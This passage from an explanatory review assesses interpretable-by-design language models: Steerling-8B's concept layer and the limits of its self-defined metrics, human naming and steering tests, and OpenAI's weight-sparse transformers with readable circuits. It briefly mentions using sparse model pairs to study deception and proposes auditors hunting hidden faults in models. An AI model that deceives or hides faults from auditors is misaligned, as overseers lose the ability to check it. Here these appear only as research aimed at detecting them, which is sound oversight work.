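The paper's other main claim is that models with the concept layer become more interpretable as they grow. This claim is based on four measures that the researchers defined themselves.

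| Measure | What it checks | Steerling's result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether named concepts match the labels on new text (lower is better) | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Whether named and unnamed concepts overlap (lower is better) | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the output that comes from concepts and not the remainder | 88% |
| Concept alignment | Whether the words a concept promotes fit its name, according to an AI judge | 3.77 out of 5 |

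All four improved with compute in the small models, but two of the results are less informative than they appear. The concept loss is averaged over about 33,700 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. In the researchers' check on new text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability, whatever the text, would also score about 0.002.

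The 88% contribution combines named and unnamed concepts. Steerling has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. A model that routed 5% of its output through named concepts and 83% through unnamed ones would get the same score. The share that comes from named concepts alone is the important figure for a reader.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of recognisable concepts that the model learned without labels, including British spelling and broken characters. People can try to name such concepts after training, but this is post-hoc interpretation again, with the same risk of plausible but wrong labels as naming a sparse autoencoder's features.

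The independence loss shows how uncertain the scaling predictions are. Steerling's actual loss was 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute but much worse than the 0.62 predicted from parameters and training tokens. The overlap had also risen sharply in the last third of the main training run.

Madsen and colleagues tested the concepts on people in two stages. Nine people first saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a particular label. They tried to name the concept and rated how coherent the words were. Across 303 responses covering 100 concepts, participants found a recognisable concept 55% of the time, a borderline one 27% and an incoherent one 17%.

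Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is reasonable evidence that the automatic names are usually sensible. But the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling's internal activity, so the study tested the concept library and not whether the concepts explain what the model does or whether seeing them helps anyone.

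A steering test addresses that question more directly. If a concept's direction works as its name suggests, strengthening it should make the concept appear in the model's text. The researchers tried this with 72 random concepts after the main training run, and an AI judge scored the results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
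| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Strengthening the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering brought out the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting did, but it made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They attributed this to the fact that the model had not been steered during training, and added a steering phase to the next stage.

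A pseudonymous commenter in a forum discussion of the *Steerling-8B* release objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong for the final step, because the concepts' contributions are part of the sum that produces the output. But a more limited version of the objection holds, because training rewards the model for matching the labels on text like its training data, and leakage could still let a concept carry more information than its name suggests.

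Guide Labs released the model, so outsiders can investigate it. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, describes running it and its steering function on a small Nvidia computer. But that was a trial of the software, and the evidence for the main claims still comes from the developer. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in those claims, since Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, announced a platform built on Steerling.

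### Making the whole network sparse

A rival approach is to make the network itself readable, including the part that Steerling leaves opaque. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

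The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. Fixing everything outside the circuits at its average activity preserved performance on the tasks, while disabling the circuits severely reduced it.

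Another circuit gave stronger evidence, because understanding it let the researchers predict a mistake. The model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

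Gao and colleagues estimate that these more readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. They have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and do not expect the method to produce frontier models. Even the small circuits each took about a day of a researcher's time, and the three they studied closely looked simple.

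A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights in the coding model and in a small model trained on simple stories. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This supports the view that sparsity makes networks easier to understand, but the paper does not address how to make sparse models more efficient.

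Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their internal activity. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. They propose using such pairs to study narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. This would take fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.

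Steerling and the sparse models need different amounts of computing power, largely because they differ in how much of their computation they make readable. Steerling adds a readable final step to an ordinary network, while sparse training constrains every connection. Barez and colleagues list several designs besides weight sparsity, including networks with sparse attention and networks that replace the usual building blocks with curves a person could plot.

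### Whether readable models help their readers

Researchers have tested few of these designs with their intended users, even though the apartment-price experiments showed that people can read a model's formula and still miss its mistakes.

Work on agents has the same gap. Yang and colleagues had not tested whether their agent's highlighted regions helped non-experts. Iyer and colleagues did test their explanations with people. They gave an agent information about the objects on the screen, then showed participants which objects had influenced its moves in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Participants described the agent's behaviour and predicted its next action significantly better with these pictures than without them. Because the study used 40 students and a proxy task, it is evidence that people understood the agent better, but not that they could supervise it.

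The experts who have read the sparse circuits are the researchers who built the models and chose the tasks. A fairer test would give outside auditors a model with a hidden fault. Some would get the readable model, and others an equally accurate opaque model with the same fault, either alone or with the best post-hoc tools. Researchers would record how many auditors found the fault and how long they took. The models must be equally accurate, because a readable model that makes more mistakes could seem easier to audit just because there are more mistakes to find.
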